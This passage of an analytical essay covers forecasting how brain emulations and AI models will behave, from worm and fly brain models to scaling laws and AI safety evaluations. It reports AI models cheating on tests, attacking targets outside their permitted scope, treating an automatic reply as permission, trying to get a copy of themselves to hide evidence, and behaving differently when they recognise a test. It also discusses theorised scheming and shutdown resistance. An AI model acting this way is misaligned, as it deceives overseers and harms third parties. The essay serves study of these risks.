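The value of f depends partly on what the engineers reproduce. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out eleven levels of detail. The coarsest treats the brain as a set of modules with known functions. Finer levels represent individual neurons firing, then the electrical behaviour of each part of a neuron, then its chemistry and proteins. The finest reach single molecules and quantum effects. A model that is too coarse leaves out something that affects behaviour, while beyond a certain level extra detail adds nothing. Nobody knows which level that is. Participants in the workshop behind the paper favoured a level near detailed electrical behaviour.

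The roadmap also distinguishes degrees of success. A model might produce brain activity typical of humans, or activity closer to one particular person's than to anyone else's. Another criterion is whether the emulation can fill a human social role, such as a job. An emulation of an honest accountant could meet this criterion by doing the accounts well, even if it was dishonest.

Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is that engineers can emulate a brain using a database of its parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, without understanding how the brain works as a whole, much as someone can copy a program without knowing what it is for. This would make emulation more feasible but an emulation's behaviour harder to predict, because engineers could finish one without a theory of why it behaves as it does. Until they ran it, most of their evidence about its behaviour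 would come from the life of the person whose brain they had copied.

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the workshop, told the AI risk institute MIRI that the result was not really a roadmap. It concentrated on scanning the brain's structure and didn't deal with system identification, which means working out the rules of an unknown system from its inputs and outputs. Without those rules, even a perfect scan would show only the brain's structure, not how it works. Koene thought system identification was fundamental to deciding which level of detail is enough.

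Sandberg and Bostrom themselves wanted such gaps exposed, and they adopted Nick Szabo's proposal that the designers of an untested technology list their untested assumptions and propose experiments to check them. Szabo thought a design without such a list deserved no credibility in an important decision. The same standard would be reasonable for a forecast of an emulation's behaviour.

### Climate and weather

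Even a very good copy would soon stop doing exactly what the original does. Sandberg and Bostrom note that a network of only three neurons can be chaotic. If, for illustration, a difference between two brains doubled every tenth of a second, an error of one part in a billion would be as large as the measured value itself after about three seconds. No scan could be accurate enough to prevent this for long, even if the freebits Aaronson imagined do not exist.

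Brains are noisy, yet people remain recognisably themselves. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore ask only that an emulation stay within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise. In a talk, Sandberg compared this to simulating the atmosphere and said that emulators are interested in climate, not weather. Predicting whether someone will refuse an order next Tuesday is like forecasting rain on a particular day. A disposition is more like climate, because it concerns how often the person would refuse such orders across many occasions, and errors too small to affect that frequency don't matter.

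One listener replied that many people would care about the weather as well as the climate. A small fluctuation might lead an emulated person to miss a marriage or a career that the original would have had, and a different life would eventually produce a different character. A forecast of someone's disposition therefore becomes less reliable the longer they live. The listener granted that the missed life might as easily have been worse as better. That may reassure a person who is thinking of being copied, but it doesn't help an operator who wants to know whether the character that made the emulation trustworthy will last.

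A rare act is also more likely to happen at least once when there are many copies, just as it is over many subjective years, so a disposition that makes one person reliable may not be enough for a workforce of copies.

### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, is the oldest test of whether wiring is enough to predict behaviour. John White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986, including about 5,000 chemical synapses, after 15 years of tracing neurons by hand through electron microscope images. Forty years later, nobody has made a faithful emulation of the worm.

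One reason is that the wiring diagram doesn't give the strength of each connection or show every way in which neurons communicate. Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring implied, because neurons also influence each other through chemicals released outside synapses. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says that no simulation yet includes the worm's neuropeptides, which are among these chemicals, and that 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age.

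OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl, but its simulated neurons have sent signals to the body without receiving sensory signals back. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, adds that feedback. Zhao and colleagues built detailed models of 136 neurons and connected them to a simulated body with 96 muscles. They checked the electrical behaviour of five neurons against measurements from real ones, then adjusted the connections until the correlations in the network's activity resembled those recorded in worms. The simulated worm moves towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag.

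This is a prediction of only one behaviour, and the researchers had tuned the network's activity to match real worms. It doesn't show whether the model would act like a worm in a situation nobody had prepared it for. The model couldn't yet reproduce other worm behaviours, such as learning to avoid a smell associated with harm.

Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks to predict worms' neural activity without modelling the biology. Using recordings from 284 worms, they could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. Doubling the data reduced the error by a factor of about 1.57. At that rate, predicting nine times as far ahead, or roughly two minutes, would take about 30 times as much data, from some 8,400 worms. The networks do not predict the worm's behaviour.

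The history of attempts to emulate the worm is good evidence that a map of the wiring is not enough to emulate a brain. It is weaker evidence that emulation is impossible, because researchers lacked the tools to record and stimulate most of the worm's neurons until recently, and fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation, by the report's estimate. Most of the worm's neurons also don't fire in the all-or-nothing way that human ones do, so the difficulties of emulating it may not carry over to people.

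### Two models of the fly

The best results from modelling a brain's wiring have come from the fruit fly. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) modelled more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses of an adult fly's brain, using a complete map of its connections and predictions of whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. Every model neuron followed the same simple rule, adding up its inputs, losing some of the total over time, and firing when the total reached a threshold.

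The researchers fitted only one number, the strength of a synapse, which they assumed was the same for all synapses. They set it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made a motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding organ fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then stimulated other sensory neurons in the model and compared the results with recordings from real flies. They also switched neurons on or off in both the model and living flies. The model correctly predicted which neurons respond to tastes and take part in feeding, and identified parts of the circuit that flies use to groom their antennae.

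The model has only one fitted number, so most of this success must come from the wiring. The grooming results are more impressive than the feeding results because the researchers set that number using the feeding circuit. But the model has no body, so it predicts only that a motor neuron will fire, and the researchers infer that a fly would extend its feeding organ. Its neurons are also silent until someone stimulates them, so it can't predict what a fly would do spontaneously. An emulation turning on its operators would be a spontaneous act of this kind.

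Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled part of the fly's visual system, about 45,000 neurons in 721 repeating columns. The wiring determined which neurons were connected, but not how strongly they responded. To find the response strengths, the researchers trained the network to detect motion in clips from an animated film, assuming that this part of the brain detects motion, among other things. The trained network then reproduced responses that biologists had measured in real neurons, including neurons that react to movement in one direction. When the researchers scrambled the wiring or changed which connections were inhibitory, the network did much worse.

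This is a prediction of activity, and it depended on knowing the task beforehand. Researchers can guess what a motion detector is for, but they would find it much harder to name the task that shaped a person's loyalty or resentment. If they trained a model of a person's brain to be loyal, its loyalty would be evidence about the training, not the person.

Neither model tests whether a scan captures what distinguishes one individual from another. Genetically identical flies differ in habits that last for days, such as a preference for turning left. A more relevant experiment would be to record a fly's turning habits, scan its brain and check whether a model built from the scan had the same habits.

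### Newer results and the human brain

A 2025 experiment with a larval zebrafish shows how hard it can be to predict an individual brain's activity in a new situation. Alexander Immer and colleagues trained a model on eight tasks, using two hours of recordings from about 70,000 neurons in one fish. On a ninth task, which was left out of the training, the model predicted the next moment fairly well but did worse further ahead. Adding recordings from two other fish didn't help. This is a single result on a new test, and later methods may make better use of data from other animals, but for now it is a small reason not to assume that data from many brains will let us forecast a particular one.

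In another zebrafish study, researchers modelled the system that keeps the fish in place in a current, then used the model to control a robot. The robot held its position in moving water using only vision. This is again behaviour, though it is a reflex rather than a choice.

Human data are far behind. In the largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped in full detail, about a cubic millimetre, researchers had checked only 104 of some 16,000 neurons by hand. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which Shiu helped to write, concludes that recording the activity of every cell in a human brain will probably never be possible, so models will have to rely on "massive extrapolations from animal studies".

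Critics writing in 2026 think this undermines the idea of a human reference class. If engineers use machine learning to fill the gaps in a scan, they may get a mind that resembles the person for 30 seconds and then diverges as its artificial learning rules take over. The critics also point out that the minimum standard in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* doesn't seem to require the lasting brain changes on which memories, grudges, plans and shifts of loyalty depend. A model could therefore pass every short test but lack the process by which a person turns against an employer.

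Animal emulations might reveal some of these failures early. According to 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation*, simpler animals will probably be emulated first, which would give society some warning. Those emulations could show whether a scan preserves an individual's habits and memories, but not how a person reacts to learning that they are a copy.

### A forecast of arrival

The best-known numerical forecast of emulation, Sandberg's (2014) *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimates when the first human emulation might arrive, not how it would behave. Sandberg assumed that an emulation requires enough affordable computing power, a way to scan a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. He used a computer to draw random values for each requirement 100,000 times, and in each scenario the emulation arrived when the last requirement was met.

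Among Sandberg's scenarios in which emulation arrives, the median date is 2064, and half the dates fall between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% fall before 2040. When he used a different set of data on the price of computing, the share before 2040 rose to 10%, but the share of scenarios in which computers never became powerful enough also rose, from 20% to 51%. Sandberg called the inputs "the author's own guesses" and advised readers to be very skeptical of the predictions.

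Sandberg also left out the probability that emulation is impossible, for instance because brains aren't computable or because no scan can capture what matters. He wrote that this probability "cannot be estimated". He also thought we can't tell how long the neuroscience will take until we know which past projects it resembles, and that we would learn this too late for it to be useful. He guessed a distribution anyway, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

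The model bears on the conditions in which emulations would arrive, but not on whether they would cooperate. If computing power is the last requirement to be met, emulations will be expensive at first, and working animal models will probably exist beforehand. If neuroscience comes last, computers may already be powerful enough to run huge numbers of emulations, or very fast ones, as soon as anyone knows how. The second case would bring the changes for which human evidence is weakest and leave the least time to study them. A forecaster who gives a single probability of hostile behaviour is averaging over both cases.

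### Hanson's forecast of conduct

The fullest attempt to predict what emulations would do is Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016). Hanson assumes that emulations ("ems") arrive before other human-level AI, and that their makers can copy brains but can't change them much. He then applies standard economics and social science to this scenario. In the world he predicts, copying is cheap, so competition drives wages down to roughly the cost of running an em. Most ems are copies of a small number of unusually productive people, and a typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human. Ems work most of the time, and many are short-lived copies made to do one task and then retired or ended.

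Employers would copy people who are willing to make short-lived copies of themselves, so Hanson doesn't need to know how the average person would feel about it. Suppose only one person in 10,000 would willingly make a copy that lasts an afternoon. If that person also does good work, nearly all emulations might soon share the attitude. Selection can make a population easier to predict than an individual, but it can also make ordinary people a misleading reference class. Hanson also uses incentives to predict that emulations would mostly leave human property alone, because they would depend on the same laws to protect their own, much as workers today rarely rob pensioners as a group.

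He expected his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions held, and at least 10% without that condition. He deserves credit for giving figures and for separating the conditional one from the other. But nobody could check their accuracy, because he didn't say what counts as a situation or as usefully informing one.

Critics disputed both the assumptions and the reasoning. The economist Bryan Caplan argued that employers would select for docility, so ems would live more like slaves than Hanson supposed. Caplan accepted Hanson's method but reached a different answer, which suggests that the method leaves room for quite different conclusions. Others, including Scott Alexander, doubted that ems would stay so human. Employers would want workers who had longer attention spans and enjoyed their jobs, and fast emulated researchers could experiment on copies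 to find out how to make them. If they succeeded within a few months, most of the book's evidence about humans would no longer apply.

A simpler objection, now the most damaging, is that engineered AI would take over the work before emulations could. This doesn't refute Hanson's conditional forecast, but it makes the condition less likely to be met.

### The case against emulation research

In 2026 opponents of emulation research argued that it is harmful by default, even though a true human emulation would be very valuable. They argued that before researchers can emulate a whole person, they will learn to reproduce parts of what makes brains intelligent, such as the way a patch of cortex learns. AI companies could enlarge those parts and train them for profit, producing more capable AI without human motives. On this view, solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem does harm, and a project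 is much more likely to end in that range than to finish. This argument is a broader version of Bostrom's worry about neuromorphic AI, and 80,000 Hours also warns that emulation technology could help people build less safe systems.

Let s be the probability that a research programme produces a true emulation in time to matter, and B the amount by which that would lower the risk of catastrophe. Let k be the probability that it produces useful partial results, t the probability that AI developers then exploit them, and H the amount by which that would raise the risk. The research does more harm than good if

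ktH > sB

Suppose s is 1% and B is 20 percentage points. The expected benefit is then 0.2 points. If k is 50%, t is 20% and H is 1 point, the expected harm is 0.1 points, and the research is worth doing. If H is 3 points, the expected harm is 0.3 points, and it isn't. Opponents mostly argue that partial results will come before complete ones. That is very likely true, but raising k from 50% to 100% only doubles the expected harm. The answer depends much more on s, t and H, because our estimate of each could be wrong by a factor of ten.

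One reply is that t and H are small because AI companies are making rapid progress without copying the brain. The opponents answer that emulation is worth pursuing only if brains can do something important that AI can't, in which case partial emulations may contain something worth copying. This is their best argument, because it means that B and H are likely to rise and fall together. It is hard to claim that emulations would transform the world's prospects but that their components would interest no one else.

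In another reply, Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for lessons about AI safety, agrees that a project aimed at a complete human emulation would probably do harm, but supports mapping the brain's wiring. He thinks the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, and that a complete map would add little to what thousands of existing studies have shown about it. The map could be much more useful for understanding the older structures that produce innate drives such as compassion. If he is right, H is small for this work, and the work might have benefits even if nobody completes an emulation. The formula leaves out those benefits.

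*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* reaches a sceptical conclusion by a different route. It roughly estimates the value of a $100 million investment at 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. If that means a reduction in existential risk, the whole investment would lower the risk by about 3 in a million. Nearly all the benefit comes from a scenario in which emulations greatly reduce the danger and a worldwide moratorium on advanced AI gives them time to mature, both of which are unlikely according to the post. With s that small, even a slight chance of helping AI developers would make the research harmful. A long moratorium would raise s, and if it also stopped companies from using the partial results, it would lower t.

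## Whether AI behaviour has been predicted before the system was built

Nobody has made a human brain emulation, so nobody can check a forecast of how one would behave. But AI developers train new models every few months, and people have sometimes forecast what a model would be like before it was finished. If probabilities about unbuilt systems are meaningless, these forecasts should have done no better than guesses.

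### Scaling laws

Developers begin by training a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. They grade it by its loss, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This is the logarithmic scoring rule applied to text, and a lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 1.5 means about 22%.

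The loss usually falls smoothly as developers use more computation in training. A scaling law is a formula that describes this fall, such as

L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is the loss, C is the amount of computation, b is a negative number, and c is the loss that would remain however much computation they used.

Suppose a developer trains three small models with 1, 100 and 10,000 units of computation, and their losses are 3, 2 and 1.5. The first hundredfold increase lowered the loss by 1 and the second by 0.5. The formula fits these losses if a is 2, b is about −0.15 and c is 1, and each further hundredfold increase then lowers the loss by half as much as the one before. The developer can therefore predict a loss of 1.25 for a model trained with a million units and 1.125 for one trained with 100 million, before building either.

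OpenAI did this for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its researchers fitted a formula of this kind to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Shortly after the main training run began, and without using its results, they predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code very accurately.

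They also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, using models trained with at most a thousandth as much computation. They set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was again very accurate for the third-easiest group, which the report presents in detail. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

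These results show that people can sometimes make precise predictions about a system that doesn't exist yet. But OpenAI was predicting a larger model from smaller ones trained in the same way, and it restricted the formula to problems that the smaller models could at least occasionally solve. Many of the abilities that worry people are ones that no existing model has. Trends can also reverse. On one task, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 did much better, so extending the trend would have given the wrong prediction.

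Even the loss is hard to predict far ahead, because small errors grow. If the third loss in the example were 1.52 instead of 1.50, the predicted loss for 100 million units would rise from 1.125 to about 1.18, so an error of 0.02 would grow to more than 0.05.

Researchers have also disagreed about the laws. One influential study in 2020 concluded that developers should increase a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) much faster than its training data, and another in 2022 concluded that they should increase both at the same rate. Early developers who followed the first study gave their models too little data. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that laws fitted to small models have been unreliable mainly because researchers didn't tune the training settings enough. When they tried 4 combinations of settings for each size of model, they could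 see no law. With 256 combinations, the law they fitted to models of up to 34 million parameters was accurate for a model with 268 million.

### Why task scores are harder to predict

People usually want to know what a model will be able to do, and its loss is only a rough guide to that. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results on 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18, or 39%. On the others, as the loss fell, performance declined, rose and then declined, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend.

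The trend could also depend on how researchers set up the test. In one study, performance on a set of common-sense questions rose and fell irregularly. Another study used the same training text but differed in details such as the number of answer choices, and there performance on the same questions followed a regular trend. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may remove some of these difficulties.

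Part of the problem is that small models can improve steadily at the individual steps of a task and still almost always fail the whole task. If a model must get all ten steps of a task right, its chance of completing the task rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35% as its reliability on each step rises from 50% to 70% to 90%. Someone who tests only small models therefore sees almost nothing but failures. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes giving models hints of varying strength, so that even small ones succeed often enough to measure, and then extrapolating to larger models working without hints.

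Because the loss is an average over all kinds of text, it can also hide differences that matter for a particular task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a finding that models with almost the same loss can differ substantially in what they can do. Developers also train models further after they have learned to predict text, for instance to follow instructions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that this further training can greatly change a model's performance without changing the computation used for the first stage.

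These difficulties are smaller when researchers change less. Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that models trained on the same data and with the same loss have the same abilities, whatever their size or design. A developer planning a larger version of an existing model is therefore much better placed than someone forecasting a model that a rival will train by unknown methods. But neither can use the loss to predict whether the model will do as its users ask.

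### Forecasting rare behaviour

Developers usually test a model with hundreds or thousands of requests before releasing it, while users may send billions a day. Behaviour that never appears in the tests may therefore appear after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict such behaviour from the test results.

A model's answers to the same request vary, so a request that gets only safe answers in a small test might still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful one. Jones and colleagues call this chance the request's elicitation probability, and they measure it for each request in the test. They assume that −log p falls as a power of n, where p is the highest elicitation probability expected among n requests. This is a common pattern for the largest of many values. They fit the formula to the ten highest values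 in the test and use it to estimate the highest value among a larger number of requests.

Suppose the riskiest of 10 requests typically has a 1 in 10,000 (10^−4) chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 100 (10^−2) chance. Making a hundred times as many requests halved the exponent. If another hundredfold increase halves it again, the riskiest of 100,000 requests should have a 1 in 10 (10^−1) chance, though the developer has tested only 1,000.

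Jones and colleagues first tried to predict the probability that models from Anthropic's Claude family would give a specific harmful answer about making dangerous substances. Using at most 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability that any single request would produce the answer among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those outside a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of more than a thousand on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

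They did better on questions about conduct. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as an assistant in sales, medicine and other fields, and gave it multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or moving its own data elsewhere. Their forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing such an answer were wrong by 5 percentage points on average. The forecasts that matter most are for cases where none of the instructions tested had made the model more likely than not to choose the harmful answer. The average error in those cases was 14 points, only slightly better than the simpler method's 18.

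The researchers assumed that later requests would be similar to the ones they tested, which may be wrong if people deliberately look for weaknesses. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question might also differ from what it would do with real tools. The researchers needed a finished model, so they weren't forecasting an unbuilt system, but they did estimate how likely a model was to do things nobody had yet seen it do, much as astronomers use small asteroids to estimate the risk from large ones.

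### Emergent misalignment

A small change to a finished model can have effects that are much harder to foresee. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user about them. When they then asked the model a selected set of questions on unrelated subjects, about 20% of its answers were hostile to humans or otherwise seriously harmful. The original model almost never gave such answers. The effect disappeared when the training examples were changed so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

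Emergent misalignment is when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly more generally. Before announcing that they had found this effect, Betley's team showed other researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results highly surprising.

This was a sensible way to ask, because people who already know a result tend to think they would have predicted it. The respondents rated their surprise and did not give probabilities that anyone could score, so later descriptions of the survey as a failure by experts to predict the effect go a little too far. Even well-calibrated forecasters should find some results surprising. The survey is better evidence of unawareness, because the respondents could judge the result once it was on a list, but a forecaster who had never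 thought of it would have given it no probability.

Emergent misalignment became easier to predict once researchers knew about it. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes later work that produced it in three other families of models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before the harmful training could help predict which questions it would later answer badly. A developer can now include emergent misalignment in a forecast about the next model, but cannot include effects that nobody has discovered.

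### The previous model as a reference class

The obvious way to forecast a new model's behaviour is to use the previous model's, and this sometimes works well. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating on its cybersecurity tests if it goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules forbid. The Decoder gives the cheating rates for three successive OpenAI models as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Using GPT-5.5's rate to forecast Sol's would have given an error of only 1.2 percentage points.

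METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, evaluated GPT-5 and similarly judged that small improvements to models like it were unlikely to let them automate AI research dangerously or copy themselves beyond human control. After testing a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR concluded that this judgement had been right.

In September 2026, however, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, the model that followed Sol, carried out unauthorised cyberattacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. AISI tested Astra in a simulation before its release, with the filters that normally block such activity switched off. Astra completed one kind of attack on targets outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

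A forecaster who gave each Astra run a 6.3% chance of such an attack would have had an average Brier score of about 0.259. One who knew nothing about Sol and said 50% would have scored 0.250, which is slightly better. Whether the error matters depends on the decision. If a safeguard is worth using whenever the chance of attack is above 1%, both Sol's rate and Astra's are high enough to justify it.

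Astra's higher rate could reflect a greater ability to finish attacks rather than a greater inclination to attempt them. If both models tried in 30% of runs, and Sol succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%, they would complete attacks in about 6% and 29% of runs. AISI also found that other unauthorised activity was more common with Astra, so ability may not explain the whole difference. Forecasters who use an earlier model as a reference class should estimate inclination and ability separately, since ability can change quickly even if inclination doesn't.

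It is also debatable whether all of these attacks were unauthorised. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission first, but Astra often did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local targets were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on other targets.

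OpenAI says its own tests found the opposite, with Astra better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Both findings could be correct, because the tests used different tasks. But a forecaster who asked only whether Astra would "break the rules more often than Sol" would not have known which answer to expect, because the question doesn't specify the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also forecasts misbehaviour using a simulation of the company's internal coding work. This method is closer to how people will use the model, but it still requires the model to be finished.

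Ability can change just as abruptly. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, but Sol failed every time, so a forecaster who relied on Sol's record would have wrongly predicted failure. However, the network was easier to attack than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a configuration mistake let the model reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, and that the network had no human defenders. AISI may therefore have misjudged its test as well as the models.

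According to Help Net Security, AISI concluded that earlier incidents are valuable for assessing a new model, but that a full assessment also requires finding failures no earlier model has shown. AISI calls this an "urgent and open technical question".

### Omohundro and Carlsmith

Forecasters with no earlier model to study have had to rely on theory. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to share some intermediate goals, whatever their final goals were. These include staying on, keeping the same final goals, and acquiring resources such as money and computers, all of which help a system achieve almost any final goal. He expected even a robot built only to play chess to resist being turned off, break into other machines and copy itself, unless its designers took special precautions.

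Omohundro gave no probability, and it is hard to say what would have proved him wrong. Ordinary chess programs have never resisted being turned off, but they model only the board, so he could reply that they aren't advanced enough. If a more capable system behaved well, he could say that its designers had taken the right precautions. His argument is more useful as a list of behaviours to look for than as an estimate of how often they will occur.

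In 2023, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25% that an AI system would scheme, meaning that it would behave well during training in order to gain power later. His estimate was conditional on developers using standard machine-learning methods to train systems that pursue goals and are sophisticated enough to scheme. He thought that many different goals could motivate a system to behave well in training, so training might reinforce any of them. But he also thought that scheming might not be a good way to gain power, and that the extra planning might make a system do worse in training.

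Since then, developers and testers have seen AI agents break rules and conceal misbehaviour. In 10 of 122 runs of one AISI exercise, agents also acted against real people and organisations without permission. These observations make Omohundro's concern harder to dismiss as fanciful, but they don't settle Carlsmith's forecast, because a model can do all these things without having behaved well in training as a way to gain power later.

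Even a clear answer about whether scheming occurred would be only weak evidence about whether Carlsmith's 25% was a good estimate. Suppose another forecaster had said 50%, and we initially trusted the two equally. If scheming occurred, the odds would be two to one in favour of the other forecaster. If it didn't, they would be three to two in favour of Carlsmith. If 25% were correct, we would typically need about 23 independent cases before the odds in Carlsmith's favour reached 20 to 1, and models trained by similar methods don't count as independent.

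There may be no clear answer, since a schemer, meaning an AI that behaves well in tests to hide its plans to act differently later, could pass its tests.

### Three time horizons for one model

A finished system can be tested, but the test may not produce a usable measurement. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

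The result depended on what METR did with the runs in which Sol cheated, for instance by finding hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) reported three values:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

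The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work because leaving out the cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of the three values robust. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way, whereas the rate AISI found for Sol was close to those of the models before it. How often a model cheats therefore also seems to depend on the test.

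The three values differ partly because they measure different things. A company that wants software written within the rules should care about the tasks Sol completes without cheating. Someone worried about what Sol could achieve by any available means has more reason to count at least some of the cheating. Specifying the event more precisely would help, but it wouldn't show what Sol could have done if it hadn't cheated.

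METR still concluded that Sol's abilities were probably not far beyond those of other leading models, based on scores OpenAI supplied from other benchmarks and on the long-term trend in AI progress. So METR relied partly on a reference class, even though it could run the model as often as it liked. This is reasonable when a direct measurement fails, but it shows that testers need reference classes for finished systems too, which is relevant to objections against using them for unbuilt ones.

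### Models that recognise a test

Another problem is that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is testing it. METR observed that Sol often reasoned about the test environment. AISI considered such awareness the main limitation of its Astra results, since the model may have detected that its environment was simulated.

Let w be the share of test runs in which a model recognises the test, g the rate at which it misbehaves in those runs, and m the rate at which it misbehaves in the rest. The rate the testers measure is then

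wg + (1 − w)m

The rate at which a model misbehaves in tests it doesn't recognise is a better guide to what it will do outside tests than its rate across all tests. If testers measure 2% across all tests, and the model recognises 80% of them and always behaves well in those, it misbehaves in 10% of the rest, five times the measured rate.

Recognising the simulation can also make the measured rate too high, because a model that thinks its targets are imaginary may see no harm in attacking them. Astra's measured rate of 29.2% could therefore be higher or lower than m, the rate at which it attacks when it believes its targets are real. If Astra recognised the simulation in 10% of runs, m must be between about 21% and 32%. If it did so in half of them, m could be anything from 0 to 58%. If it did so in more than about 71%, m could be anything from 0 to 100%.

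Testers can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, but the model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour. They can also look at what models do in real use. After reviewing the test records and earlier incidents, AISI thought it possible that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation, but that judgement is much less informative than a rate.

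For the same reason, a better test result isn't always reassuring. METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehave much less, since they may have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

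Emulations would raise the same difficulty. Their operators could restore a saved state after each test, so that the emulated person wouldn't remember it. But someone who had agreed to a brain scan would probably know that operators test emulations, and might suspect a test every time.

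## Whether forecasters' past records carry over

When people can't check the reasons for a forecast, they often rely on the forecaster's record. Some forecasters with good records on elections, wars and economic statistics also give probabilities that AI will cause human extinction. Their records support those probabilities only if their skill in those areas carries over to systems nobody has built.

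### The 2022 tournament

The most thorough study of this question is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. Eighty were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on questions about the next year or two, and 89 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

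In the tournament, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes it, superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups of their own type. Each group of superforecasters later merged with a group of experts, and everyone could debate again and revise their forecasts. The institute paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other people's forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce estimates both groups could accept.

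The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, with the middle half of their answers between 0.25% and 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, experts also gave a higher median than superforecasters for extinction from any cause, at 6% compared with 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

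Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence as Bayesians, but less puzzling if they were looking for arguments that confirmed what they already thought, on questions so distant that they were unlikely to be embarrassed by the answers. The participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, which fits the second explanation.

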